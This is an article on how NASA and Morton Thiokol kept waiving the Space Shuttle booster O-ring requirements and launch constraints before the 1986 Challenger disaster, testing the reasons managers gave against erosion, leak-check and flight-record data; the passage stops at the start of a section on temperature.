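# Repeated waivers of the O-ring launch constraint before the Challenger disaster

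## The booster seals and the rules for flying with a known fault

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 28 January 1986, during mission 51-L, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, and the flame had breached the external fuel tank beside it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers and usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the leak to the destruction of the rubber seals in that joint.

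NASA and its contractor had known for years that hot gas was damaging the booster seals. Engineers found the first burned O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Flights continued under a series of exceptions, including six consecutive waivers of a launch constraint between July 1985 and January 1986. The effect of those exceptions depended on how the joint worked and how NASA classified and tracked its faults.

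### How the joint sealed

Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster motors, filled steel cases with solid propellant in Utah and sent them by rail to the launch site in Florida, where crews stacked four of them to make one motor. The three joints that the crews closed there were called field joints. Another joint, the nozzle joint, connected the motor case to its nozzle. A field joint failed on Challenger, but much of the related paperwork concerns the nozzle joint.

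In a field joint, the tang, a tongue on the rim of the upper segment, fits into the clevis, a groove on the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches (about 7 millimetres) thick, run around the circumference in grooves on the inner leg of the clevis and press against the tang. The ring nearer the propellant is the primary O-ring, and the secondary sits behind it as a backup. Crews packed asbestos-filled putty between the propellant and the rings to keep the burning gas away from the rubber.

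Thiokol took the basic design from the Air Force's Titan III, a very reliable solid rocket, but the Rogers Commission found important differences. In the Titan joint, the insulation of adjoining segments fitted tightly together, so the single O-ring behind it did not normally have to take the full combustion pressure, although it could. The Shuttle's O-rings had to take that pressure because they had only putty in front of them. Thiokol had added the second O-ring for safety, but it required a longer tang, which made the joint bend more easily under pressure.

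The O-rings relied on the motor's own pressure to seal, which engineers call pressure actuation. At ignition, gas pushed the putty outward and compressed the air in front of the primary ring, and that air forced the ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed to seal, gas would reach the secondary ring and seat it in the same way. All this had to happen in the first fraction of a second, because the gap widened as the pressure rose and a ring that moved too late would let gas through.

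### Joint rotation

Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would bend the tang and the inner leg of the clevis toward each other, narrowing the gap and squeezing the rings harder. In September 1977 engineers filled a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, and the two parts bent away from each other. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, later testified that the joint had opened by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring.

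The joint is thicker and stiffer than the case walls on either side, so when pressure makes the walls bulge outward, they lever the joint open, an effect called joint rotation. According to a calculation made after the accident, the gap in an aft field joint grew by about 0.029 inches at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary.

Staff at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed about what the 1977 test meant. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall that defends the center's staff against parts of the Commission's account, describes the dispute. Thiokol pointed out that the same rings had gone through 20 pressure cycles and leaked only in the last few. It proposed careful assembly and metal shims to hold the joint tight. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, and his branch chief John Miller wanted a redesign.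 In January 1979 they called the design "completely unacceptable", partly because rotation could lift the secondary ring off the surface it was supposed to seal.

Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because one full-scale ground firing after another showed no leak. Those firings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because engineers crawled through the bore of the motor before a test and packed extra putty into any voids, so the tested joints differed from the ones that flew. In 1982 further tests persuaded Marshall's management that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, which could not be relied on to seal once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Most managers still thought it would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly.

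### Erosion and blow-by

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, the damage took different forms, and those differences mattered in later arguments about whether to fly.

Erosion is the loss of O-ring material to hot gas. A small hole in the putty can cause it by focusing the gas into a jet that burns away part of the ring, even if the ring has already sealed the gap. Engineers call this impingement erosion. On the second Shuttle flight, a jet through a hole about as wide as a pencil removed 0.053 inches from a primary ring.

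Blow-by is hot gas passing a ring before the ring seals. Inspectors recognized it after a flight by the soot it left in the grease between the two rings. It also causes a faster kind of erosion, because the gas strips material from the unsealed ring as it flows around the edge. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, described this to the Commission as a race between the ring's erosion and its sealing.

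Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall from November 1982, gave a physical reason why blow-by erosion goes deeper than impingement erosion. When the primary ring does not seal, the gas also has to fill the space behind it, so it flows for longer and burns away more rubber. Blow-by meant that the seal had failed, at least briefly, while impingement erosion damaged a seal that was still working. Mulloy relied on this distinction when he said that the program had seen "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem". That description fits a ring with impingement erosion and no soot behind it, but not one that gas has passed.

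### The leak check

After stacking a motor, crews had to test whether the rings would hold pressure. They fed compressed nitrogen through a port to fill the space between the two rings, then watched for a leak. NASA's selection officials had praised this arrangement in 1973 because it let crews test a joint without pressurizing the whole motor.

The nitrogen between the rings pushed the primary ring the wrong way. It moved the secondary ring outward, to the side of its groove where it would have to seal in flight, but it moved the primary ring inward, toward the propellant. Because combustion gas comes from the propellant side, the primary ring had to travel back across its groove at ignition before it could seal, while the gap was opening. A NASA committee that reviewed the Shuttle's flightworthiness raised this point in 1980, before the first launch.

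The putty also complicated the check. Crews first ran it at 50 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure the putty could hold by itself, so a joint could pass even though its primary ring was not sealing. NASA raised the pressure to 100 psi during 1983, then to 200 psi for field joints from the flight of February 1984 and for nozzle joints during 1985. At 200 psi the nitrogen would break through the putty, so the putty could no longer mask a bad ring. But the nitrogen also left holes in the putty that focused hot gas onto the rings. *The Challenger Accident* calls this a conundrum, because the high pressure needed to verify the rings could also put them at risk.

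### Who reviewed a flight

NASA numbered the levels of Shuttle management from the top down. Level I was Headquarters in Washington, Level II was the Shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Level III was the project offices, including the booster project at Marshall. Contractors made up Level IV. Before every launch, in a process called the Flight Readiness Review, each level had to certify to the one above it that its part of the vehicle was ready.

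| Level | Organization | Responsible official for 51-L | Step in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol | Joseph Kilminster, vice president for space booster programs | Certifies in writing that the motors are ready |
| III | Marshall booster project | Lawrence Mulloy, project manager | Reviews the contractor's certification and open problems |
| II | Johnson program office | Arnold Aldrich, program manager | Receives certification from every part of the program |
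| I | NASA Headquarters | Jesse Moore, associate administrator for space flight | Chairs the final review, about two weeks before launch |

Marshall added two steps between Levels III and II. The booster project presented to the center's Shuttle Projects Office, which staff called "Level 2-and-A-Half", and then to the center director. After the Level I review, one more meeting, known as L-1, took place 24 hours before launch and covered unfinished work, new anomalies and the weather.

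Under NASA's manuals, reviewers at the intermediate stage were supposed to judge flight readiness independently and address every open item and constraint that needed resolution before flight. To do this, they relied on information from the level below. Presentations were most detailed at the lowest level and became more general higher up, where more projects had to share the same meeting time. NASA's rules required project managers to discuss problems with the most critical hardware at Level I, but a manager who considered a problem minor might read it out as one entry on a list and describe it as "closed out".

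### Criticality and the lists of problems

How much attention a fault received depended partly on its criticality category. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's analysts assigned these categories by working out what would happen if each component failed under the most adverse conditions:

- Criticality 1: failure of the component would cause loss of life or vehicle.
- Criticality 1R: the component has a backup, and failure of both could cause loss of life or vehicle.
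- Criticality 2 and 2R: the same pair of categories, for loss of the mission.
- Criticality 3: everything else.

The R in Criticality 1R stands for redundancy. NASA gave the field joint this classification in November 1980 because it expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not. According to the same entry, nobody could verify this once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Marshall changed the field joint to Criticality 1 in December 1982 but left the nozzle joint at 1R. When investigators showed Aldrich the text of the 1980 entry after the accident, he said he would have classified the joint as Criticality 1.

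For each part it covered, the Critical Items List gave the ways the part could fail, the effect of the failure, and a "rationale for retention", the technical reason for keeping the design anyway. The December 1982 entry for the field joint listed the effect of a leak as the loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Such an entry described a permanent property of the design, whether or not anything had gone wrong in flight.

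Marshall tracked problems in its Problem Assessment System (PAS), which Rockwell contractors operated. They logged anomalies from flights, qualification tests and hardware under refurbishment, gave each problem a record number and a criticality code, and added entries as work progressed. Mulloy described PAS as a closed-loop system. A problem was supposed to stay open until engineers had corrected it and verified the correction, when a closure entry would end the tracking.

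The PAS also supplied information for the readiness reviews. At the lower levels, a quality representative received a list of open problems and checked that managers had dealt with each, so a problem missing from the list could easily go unmentioned. The records also contained errors. On 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident, the PAS still showed the field joint as Criticality 1R.

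### A standing waiver, a constraint and a waived constraint

Accounts of Challenger often use "waiver" for several different decisions. A waiver is a recorded decision by someone with authority to proceed even though a requirement or constraint is not met. NASA made such decisions about two different things for the booster joints.

One was a design requirement that most shuttle systems be at least fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after a system failure. NASA classified a part that fell short of this as Criticality 1 and could use it only with a waiver. Levels I and II granted one for the field joint in March 1983. This standing waiver covered every later flight, and nobody had to renew it or review the reasons for it.

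A launch constraint, by contrast, bars launch until engineers resolve an open problem or give a written reason why it will not occur on the next flight. NASA's problem-reporting rules required project offices to tell Level II about any constraint they imposed. The constraint in this case dates from July 1985 and followed damage to a nozzle joint, a different joint from the one in the 1983 waiver.

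Waiving a constraint lets one flight launch with the problem unresolved. The constraint still applies to the next flight, so someone has to decide again whether to waive it. Mulloy had the authority to waive constraints on the boosters, and he waived this one for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that he understood a constraint to mean that his project had to examine the latest damage at each readiness review and show that it was still within its experience base, meaning earlier test and flight results. On that understanding, a launch could go ahead once the managers had discussed the problem. The Commission took the stricter view that a constraint comes from a safety issue serious enough to justify not launching.

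The 1983 waiver was therefore separate from the six later ones. It came from higher officials, excused a different joint from a different rule, and had no end date. The six later waivers came from one project manager, and each covered a single launch. Together they are a recurring waiver, in which the same requirement is set aside for each new flight while the underlying problem remains open. A recurring waiver at least requires a new decision each time, as long as the problem stays on the list. Closing the problem takes it off the list and ends the constraint, so later flights no longer need a waiver.

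## The standing waiver of March 1983

Marshall engineers had been objecting to the field joint for more than five years when NASA Headquarters granted the waiver that allowed its continued use. Their objections were based on joint rotation, and by the end of 1982 their managers had accepted the central part of the argument. NASA then reclassified the joint and waived the requirement it no longer met, without changing the design.

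### Objections before the first flight

The earliest written objection that the Rogers Commission cited dates from 2 September 1977. Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the booster motor, reported that a development motor had been assembled with a gap at an O-ring that the metal should have been squeezing. He wanted the design corrected to prevent this. That October, Leon Ray rated "no change" as unacceptable in a study of joint leakage, because the tang could move outward and open a leak. He recommended redesigning the tang and tightening the tolerances on the clevis.

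Eudy then received two memos signed by Ray's branch chief, John Miller, though the Commission later learned that Ray had written both. In the first, from January 1978, Ray wrote, "We see no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards," and warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure unless shims kept enough pressure on the rings. Miller got no response and sent the second memo a year later. In it, Ray described the danger to the secondary ring and objected that rotation pushed the primary ring into a gap too large for accepted O-ring practice. He also pointed out that Thiokol's contract required every high-pressure seal in the case to be verifiable, but tests had shown the secondary seal to be unsatisfactory.

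A copy of the second memo went to George Hardy, who then managed the booster project. Investigators found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo.

In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, Precision Rubber Products and Parker Seal. Eudy joined him at Precision, where staff told them that the gap was larger than any they had encountered and that NASA should consider a different type of seal. Thiokol held its own talks with Parker. Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol told the Rogers Commission that Parker had also objected to the configuration at first, but had later said it could understand the choice given Thiokol's test results.

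### A backup that nobody could verify

In 1980, a year before the first launch, the committee that reviewed the Shuttle's flightworthiness listed the redundancy of the O-rings among its concerns. It also noted, from a telephone conference, that the second ring was mainly for testing the first and that redundancy was not a requirement. Hardy, of the booster project, later testified that this idea was "totally foreign" to him because NASA had required a redundant joint.

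In May 1980 the committee asked for full-scale tests, including a burst test of a motor case with one O-ring removed. One of the two rings had failed and leaked in an earlier burst test. NASA replied that its existing tests and those under way on a lighter case met the intent of the request, and that larger O-rings and thicker shims gave the joint adequate safety factors. The committee's propulsion group accepted the motor's certification on 15 September.

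On 24 November 1980 NASA entered the joint on the Critical Items List as Criticality 1R, the rating for components with a backup. But the entry stated that if the primary ring failed after the joint had rotated, "It is not known if the secondary O-ring would successfully reseal".

The joint needed no waiver while it was classified 1R, as it was on the first five Shuttle missions, from April 1981 to November 1982.

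### The case for a single seal

The 1982 tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the joint to Criticality 1. The new entry classified a leak past the primary ring as a single-failure point. It therefore had to include a justification for keeping a joint that might have only one working seal, a condition called the "simplex mode" in the entry.

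Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written that justification on 1 December. He cited the Titan's record, leak tests, water-pressure tests of the case and static firings of whole motors. All of this evidence concerned how well the primary ring sealed. Some of it was weaker than it looked, because the Titan had tighter insulation and the static-test joints had extra putty.

McIntosh also cited a pressure test of a lightweight case in which the center joint had moved only 0.030 inches, and concluded that this movement "will not unseat the secondary O-ring at operating pressures". If he was right, the joint had a backup and did not belong in Criticality 1; otherwise, the case for flying depended on the primary ring alone. Because the document included both arguments, a reviewer who was uneasy about relying on a single ring could take comfort from the claim that it had a backup.

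McIntosh seems to have believed the second argument. When Commission staff asked what it would have taken to make the joint 1R after the change, he answered, "I thought it was already 1R." When reminded that it was not, he said he had hoped the test data would restore the rating, "but it didn't".

Ray and Miller disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened, and the two sides eventually sent the question to a "referee" for testing. The testing was unfinished when Challenger flew. The argument in 1982 and 1983 was only about the dimensions of the metal parts. Nobody considered resiliency, the ability of the rubber to spring back and follow the metal as the gap widened, or how cold might slow it.

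### Paragraph 2.8 and the signatures

The reclassified joint breached paragraph 2.8 of the Space Shuttle Program Requirements Document, dated 30 June 1977. The paragraph covered every flight subsystem except primary structure, thermal protection and pressure vessels, and required that redundancy "shall not be less than fail-safe". The joint could not meet that standard because its primary O-ring was a single-failure point. NASA had to redesign the joint, stop flying it or waive the requirement.

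The Program Requirements Control Board was formally responsible for such decisions, but it did not meet on this one. According to the Rogers Commission, Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle program manager at Johnson, obtained written concurrence from some of the center's organizations and approved the new criticality rating based on a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy. Board representatives signed the document individually. Lunney then signed the waiver request to Headquarters, and L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator for space flight, approved it on 28 March 1983.

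A meeting might well have reached the same result, since most of the people involved thought the joint was sound. But it would have given someone a chance to ask, in front of the others, why the justification for flying on one seal relied partly on the second seal.

Weeks told the Rogers Commission that he had signed because of the 1980 flightworthiness review. He said people in the program regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". But that favorable review was two and a half years old. It predated the first Shuttle flight, the erosion found after the second, and the 1982 tests that had led Marshall to drop the R, which made the waiver necessary.

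The next mission, STS-6, lifted off on 4 April, a week after Weeks signed the waiver. Arnold Aldrich said in an interview that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly, as did Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver review at Johnson. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the launch. The sequence of events supports Aldrich and Kohrs at least in part, because STS-6 was the first flight after the reclassification and so the first that needed the waiver, but it does not show why Weeks signed it.

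When inspectors took the STS-6 boosters apart, they found signs of heat on the primary rings and paths through the putty in both nozzle joints, which the waiver did not cover.

### How the 1R label survived

The managers who removed the R, for "redundant," from the joint's criticality rating still believed that the second seal provided a backup. Judson Lovingood, one of Marshall's Shuttle managers, said the joint was fully redundant unless both the dimensions of its parts combined unusually badly, leaving too little squeeze on the ring, and the motor was past roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. Hardy and Mulloy agreed.

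Lunney had approved the waiver on the same understanding. When he described it to the Commission, William Rogers replied that it sounded "almost contradictory" to remove the R and then count on redundancy. Lunney answered that removing the R meant only that NASA could not expect a backup under all circumstances.

This was a reasonable description of the hardware, and the 1982 entry stated that the secondary ring might lose compression only "in some cases". But NASA assigned criticality based on the worst case, so a joint that lacked redundancy only in that case was still Criticality 1. Neither the list entry nor the waiver included the managers' qualification about tolerances, so the waiver did not require anyone to show that the joints on a particular flight avoided the dangerous combination.

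Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that his project checked the tang and clevis dimensions before each flight. In the worst case, he said, a ring installed with only 0.020 inches of squeeze would have none left once the joint had opened by 0.032 inches. He said that every case joint flown, except one on STS-4, had dimensions that kept the secondary ring squeezed. The STS-4 boosters sank, so nobody could inspect that joint afterward. The checks did not account for how far the segments had gone out of round, which could make the gap vary around the joint. Mulloy called this omission "an obvious oversight".

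Rogers and the Commission's executive director, Alton Keel, pressed Mulloy on how he could cite redundancy for a joint listed as Criticality 1, as a 1985 readiness review had. Mulloy conceded that the list's wording "could have been clearer" but maintained that the second ring was a redundant seal.

The Rogers Commission found that several documents Thiokol and Marshall used to track O-ring erosion still listed the field joint as 1R long after December 1982. Anyone who relied on those documents would have thought the damaged seal had a backup. Some Thiokol engineers and officials said they had never been notified of the reclassification or the waiver. But the Commission concluded from the distribution lists and approval signatures, including that of Thiokol's operations manager at Marshall, that the company had apparently received copies and taken part in the change.

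### A waiver with no date for review

The waiver Weeks signed covered 20 launches, from STS-6 to Challenger's last. When he signed it, inspectors had found damage in a field joint after only one flight. By January 1986, they had found erosion, soot or signs of heat in field joints after six more flights. The waiver had no expiry date or review condition requiring anyone to compare those findings with McIntosh's justification.

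Other parts of the justification also became outdated. NASA switched putties in the summer of 1983 because the original manufacturer had stopped making the old one, and then raised the leak-check pressure. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of United Space Boosters, compared the Titan and Shuttle joints in a memo to Mulloy. He judged the Shuttle's more likely to fail, especially since its secondary seal might sometimes not be fully effective. His judgment weakened the comparison with the Titan on which McIntosh had relied. In the spring of 1985 Thiokol measured how well the rings sprang back at 100, 75 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which the 1982 analysis had not covered.

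NASA and Thiokol engineers discussed much of this as it arose, but they treated it as a series of separate problems, a habit the readiness reviews reinforced. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor under Mulloy, testified to the Rogers Commission that each review dealt with problems from past flights and with significant waivers or deviations that arose in manufacturing. A standing design waiver fell into neither group. Because NASA had excused the joint from paragraph 2.8, a check against the program's requirements would also have found nothing to resolve. The reviewers could keep asking whether the latest erosion was acceptable without reconsidering whether one dependable ring was enough.

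Standing waivers have a practical justification, since a design feature does not change between launches and managers who have to sign the same reasons before every flight may stop reading them. NASA could have kept this benefit and still tied the waiver to the evidence behind it, so that it lapsed if gas passed a primary ring in a field joint. Inspectors first found soot behind such a ring after mission 51-C in January 1985, a year before the Challenger accident. In one of that flight's joints, the heat had also reached the secondary ring.

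## Checking the reasons given for the waivers

Lawrence Mulloy imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 because a primary ring in one of mission 51-B's nozzle joints had never sealed. He then waived it for the six flights from 51-F to 61-C. At the Rogers Commission's final hearing, on 2 May 1986, he read out part of the tracking entry for 51-F. The entry cited a leak check of the joint, a hot-gas test in which rings had survived 0.125 inches of erosion, and a mathematical model that predicted at most 0.075 inches of erosion in the secondary ring. Mulloy also told the Commission that crews now checked the nozzle joints at 200 psi, that the secondary ring would work if the primary failed, and that his project had compared new damage with its past experience.

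NASA and Thiokol already had most of the data needed to check these reasons. The erosion limit had the best physical argument, but the limit applied only to a ring that sealed.

### The erosion limit

Hot gas burns the primary ring as it rushes through a hole in the putty into the small space in front of the ring. The flow and the burning stop when the pressure in that space matches the pressure in the motor. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber before then. In a laboratory test at 3,000 psi, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, that margin was the basis for approving flights with known erosion.

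That difference is 0.005 inches, less than 6 percent of the predicted maximum. Mulloy described a much wider margin to the Commission, "a factor of two and a half". He had divided 0.125 inches, the deepest erosion at which a ring had sealed in later tests, by 0.053 inches, the worst inspectors had found in a field joint. But a safety margin has to cover the worst possible damage, which Thiokol put at 0.090 inches. Alton Keel of the Commission pointed out that the readiness reviews had compared 0.090 inches with 0.095, and Mulloy agreed that this left a margin of about 5 percent.

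Accounts differ on where the 0.125 figure came from. Mulloy attributed it to a series of "maybe ten" hot-gas tests. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, remembered tests in which someone had cut rubber away from the ring. The Commission did find a 1983 readiness review that cited a ring sealing with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Managers began relying on the 0.095 figure a year later.

The failed primary ring on 51-B had lost 0.171 inches, about 60 percent of its thickness and 1.9 times the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches. Mulloy replied that the prediction was for a ring that seals, whereas this one had suffered the deeper erosion that comes with blow-by. He called the model "absolutely correct" for a ring that seals, then withdrew "absolutely" when Keel objected.

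Mulloy's distinction is sound physics, but it makes the limit a much weaker reason to fly, because a prediction that assumes the ring will seal cannot show that it will. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that managers had relied on the same kind of analysis for the field joint, so the failure in the nozzle joint should have made them doubt both. By then Marshall also knew that gas could get past a primary ring in a field joint, because it had done so in two joints on mission 51-C that January.

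After 51-B, engineers extended the model to cover a primary ring that never sealed. The new version predicted up to 0.075 inches of erosion on the secondary ring, compared with the 0.032 inches found on 51-B. Mulloy said that it matched the flight damage well and that tests supported it. But 51-B was the only recorded flight with this kind of failure, and engineers had built the new version in response to it.

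In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman described a more basic weakness in the erosion model. The model used ordinary physics to calculate the heat where the gas jet struck the ring, but it converted that heat into lost rubber with a formula fitted to data on a similar material. In that formula, erosion rises as the 0.58 power of the heat, so doubling the heat increases erosion by about half. The data points were widely scattered, some twice as high as the fitted curve and some half as high. Actual erosion could therefore be double the prediction for this reason alone, and the jet's unpredictable strength added further uncertainty.

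The table applies this factor of two to each of the predictions that managers used.

| Prediction | Predicted maximum (inches) | Deepest erosion at which a test ring sealed (inches) | Margin over prediction | Twice the prediction (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary ring, as briefed in 1984 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 6% | 0.180 |
| Primary ring, with later test results | 0.090 | 0.125 | 39% | 0.180 |
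| Primary ring, revised model | 0.070 | 0.125 | 79% | 0.140 |
| Secondary ring, after 51-B | 0.075 | 0.125 | 67% | 0.150 |

In every row, twice the predicted erosion is more than the erosion at which tests had shown a ring sealing. Mulloy told Feynman that he had not known about the scatter. He also said that the model agreed well with results from a test rig containing a full-size groove and a short length of ring. That agreement was evidence for the model, but the margins were too small to allow for the scatter in the data the model was based on.

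Some officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because erosion on 51-C had reached only a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers include a safety factor to cover unexpected loads and hidden flaws, so a beam that cracks under the expected load has no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed.

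### The 200 psi leak check

Crews had leak-tested 51-B's nozzle joints at only 100 psi. Mulloy's project concluded that the failed ring had never been able to seal and that the putty had hidden the fault, which it could not do at 200 psi. This explanation identified a cause and a remedy, and reviewers could check it against the results of later flights.

The Rogers Commission reported that nozzle O-ring damage became more common as the pressure rose, from 12 percent of flights at 50 psi to 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. The Commission's own flight-by-flight table gives a slightly different figure for 100 psi. The counts below leave out STS-4, whose boosters sank.

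| Nozzle leak-check pressure | Flights inspected | Flights with nozzle O-ring damage | Rate from these counts | Rate the Commission reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | 7 | 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 100 psi | 8 | 5 | 63% | 56% |
| 200 psi | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |

When Keel put similar counts to Mulloy at the Rogers Commission's hearing, Mulloy answered that other things had changed besides pressure. NASA had switched to a different putty and changed how crews applied it, and reused motor segments had probably gone further out of round. Lawrence Wear, Mulloy's motor manager, said that engineers at both organizations had tried and failed to find out which factor mattered.

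The flight record gives this objection some support. Thirteen of the 23 inspected flights had nozzle damage. If those 13 had been scattered at random, there would be about a 1.2 percent chance of finding at most one among the seven flights checked at 50 psi. But six of those seven flights also used the old putty, while every flight checked at a higher pressure used the new one, so the counts cannot separate the effect of pressure from that of the putty. Comparing the flights checked at 100 psi with those at 200 psi avoids this problem, but chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between those two groups about 28 percent of the time.

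The evidence for field joints is weaker still. The Commission wrote that "over half" of missions had field-joint erosion or blow-by after the leak-check pressure for those joints rose to 200 psi, but its table shows either problem on five of those 15 flights. A sixth, 41-C, had only signs of heat on an O-ring.

Even with these uncertainties, the leak check was not a good reason to waive the constraint. Mulloy offered the higher pressure as a fix, so he needed evidence that it worked. Nozzle joints checked at 200 psi were still coming back damaged, and a reviewer could see that without proving that the higher pressure caused the damage.

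Mission 51-D, in April 1985, had erosion in both nozzle joints after a 200 psi check. Mulloy could have called this ordinary erosion of rings that had sealed. That would not explain 51-G, which flew on 17 June. Both of its nozzle joints had passed a 200 psi check, and both had blow-by as well as erosion, so gas had got past the primary rings before they sealed.

The Commission's flight history does not record when inspectors found the damage on 51-G. The failed joint on 51-B was taken apart 57 days after launch. If 51-G took as long, the results would have arrived around 13 August, after 51-F had flown but before 51-I launched on 27 August. Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA Headquarters on 19 August and listed the earlier cases of erosion, so they probably knew about 51-G by then. They also said it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed a 200 psi check and met limits on contamination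 and O-ring squeeze.

Before the first waiver, gas had already passed the primary ring in two field joints on 51-C, although crews had checked both joints at 200 psi. The check could show that a ring held pressure on the ground, but not that it would cross its groove and seal in time at ignition. No nozzle ring checked at 200 psi is known to have failed completely as the one on 51-B had, so the higher pressure may have removed that particular fault, but it clearly did not keep gas from passing the primary ring.

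Engineers had also warned about the leak check's side effects. In February 1984 John Miller at Marshall called its possible effect on the putty an "urgent concern" that needed full-scale tests. Two months later Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded that the higher pressure might increase the chance of erosion. Marshall had asked Thiokol for data on how the check affected the putty in December 1983, and Marshall staff were still complaining in March 1985 that Thiokol had done nothing. Mulloy agreed that blow holes in the putty were the main cause of erosion and that the leak check could make them. But he maintained that even Miller would not have recommended lowering the pressure, because the check could then miss a bad O-ring.

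### The backup ring

The entry for 51-F also relied on the secondary ring. Commission member Arthur Walker asked Mulloy whether he had been relying on it. Mulloy first said no, because the 200 psi check had made a repeat unlikely. He then conceded, "We were relying on the redundancy, yes."

This was reasonable for the joint under constraint, because NASA still classified the nozzle joint as having a backup, and on 51-B the secondary ring had held. But the primary ring had failed completely, and the crew's safety had then depended on a secondary ring that was also eroding. Mulloy relied on the extended erosion model to argue that the secondary ring would hold again, and the model's margin was uncertain.

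The argument was much weaker for the field joint, whose backup rating NASA had withdrawn in 1982, but managers continued to cite a backup there. In February 1985, the Level I readiness review accepted the damage from 51-C as a risk, partly on the grounds of "redundancy".

Russell explained the limits of the secondary O-ring as a backup in a letter to Marshall on 9 August 1985. He wrote that the secondary ring in a field joint would seal if the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. It was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing between 330 and 600 milliseconds. Thiokol saw no reason to expect the primary ring to fail after the ignition period. Its argument therefore depended on any failure of the primary ring happening early.

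Keel asked Mulloy whether putty that could hide a leak during a ground check might also delay the gas pressure that seated the primary ring at ignition. Mulloy said this had not occurred to him, because the pressure came from the opposite direction. After the accident, NASA's accident analysis team (1986) found that putty conditioned in humid air could delay the pressure rise at the ring by 530 milliseconds at 75°F. Russell's figures gave the backup ring only a slight chance of sealing that late.

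The team warned that its rigs did not fully reproduce a flight joint and that the putty's behavior varied greatly. Its result still supports a concern that Roger Boisjoly raised in a memo to Thiokol's vice president of engineering on 31 July 1985. He wrote that if what happened to the nozzle joint on 51-B happened to a field joint, the outcome would be a "jump ball". Mulloy's constraint covered the nozzle joint, which had a fairly dependable backup, but the tracking record for the field joint carried no constraint.

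### Within the experience base

Managers accepted new damage if it fell within what they had already seen, which Wear called the data base. This rule could reveal a sudden change, as it did after 51-B. But each flight that survived worse damage widened the range they considered acceptable. William Rogers told Wear that the argument seemed to turn a near-accident into a reason for confidence.

Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". At the hearing, he had asked Mulloy why the damage could not be a little worse on the next flight. Mulloy answered that tests and calculations had set a limit on possible erosion, so this argument too depended on the erosion model.

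A simple calculation shows how little a run of safe flights can prove. Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in loss, and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The probability of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention rejects any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest value that remains, the 95 percent upper bound:

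*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound on the risk is about 39 percent for the six waived flights and about 12 percent for all 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last. These are the highest risks that the safe flights alone do not rule out, and the true risk could have been far lower. NASA management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by this method would take roughly 300,000 safe flights in a row.

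Other rockets offered better evidence about the risk. Feynman reported a study by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that special care over parts and inspection could bring it below 1 in 100. At 1 in 50 for each booster, a Shuttle with two boosters would have about a 4 percent risk per flight. It would still have a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the Shuttle's record was compatible with a dangerous booster.

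The calculation assumes that all the flights were alike, but the putty, leak-check pressure and wear on reused segments all changed over the program. Joint temperatures on the six waived flights ranged from 58 to 81°F, and the Commission put Challenger's at 31°F, so even the 39 percent bound does not apply to Challenger's launch.

Counting only losses also ignores useful evidence. An empty chamber in Russian roulette leaves no mark, but five of the six waived flights, all except 51-J, returned with burned, sooted or heated O-rings. Feynman argued that erosion and blow-by were warnings, and that a joint behaving in an unexpected and poorly understood way could behave worse next time.

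The rule would have stopped the January launch if it had been applied consistently. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Keel pointed out that the engineers were using the same reasoning that Marshall had used to justify flying. Wear replied that the cold flight a year earlier was within his data base, but he conceded under questioning that the conditions for 51-L were not.

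### Temperature

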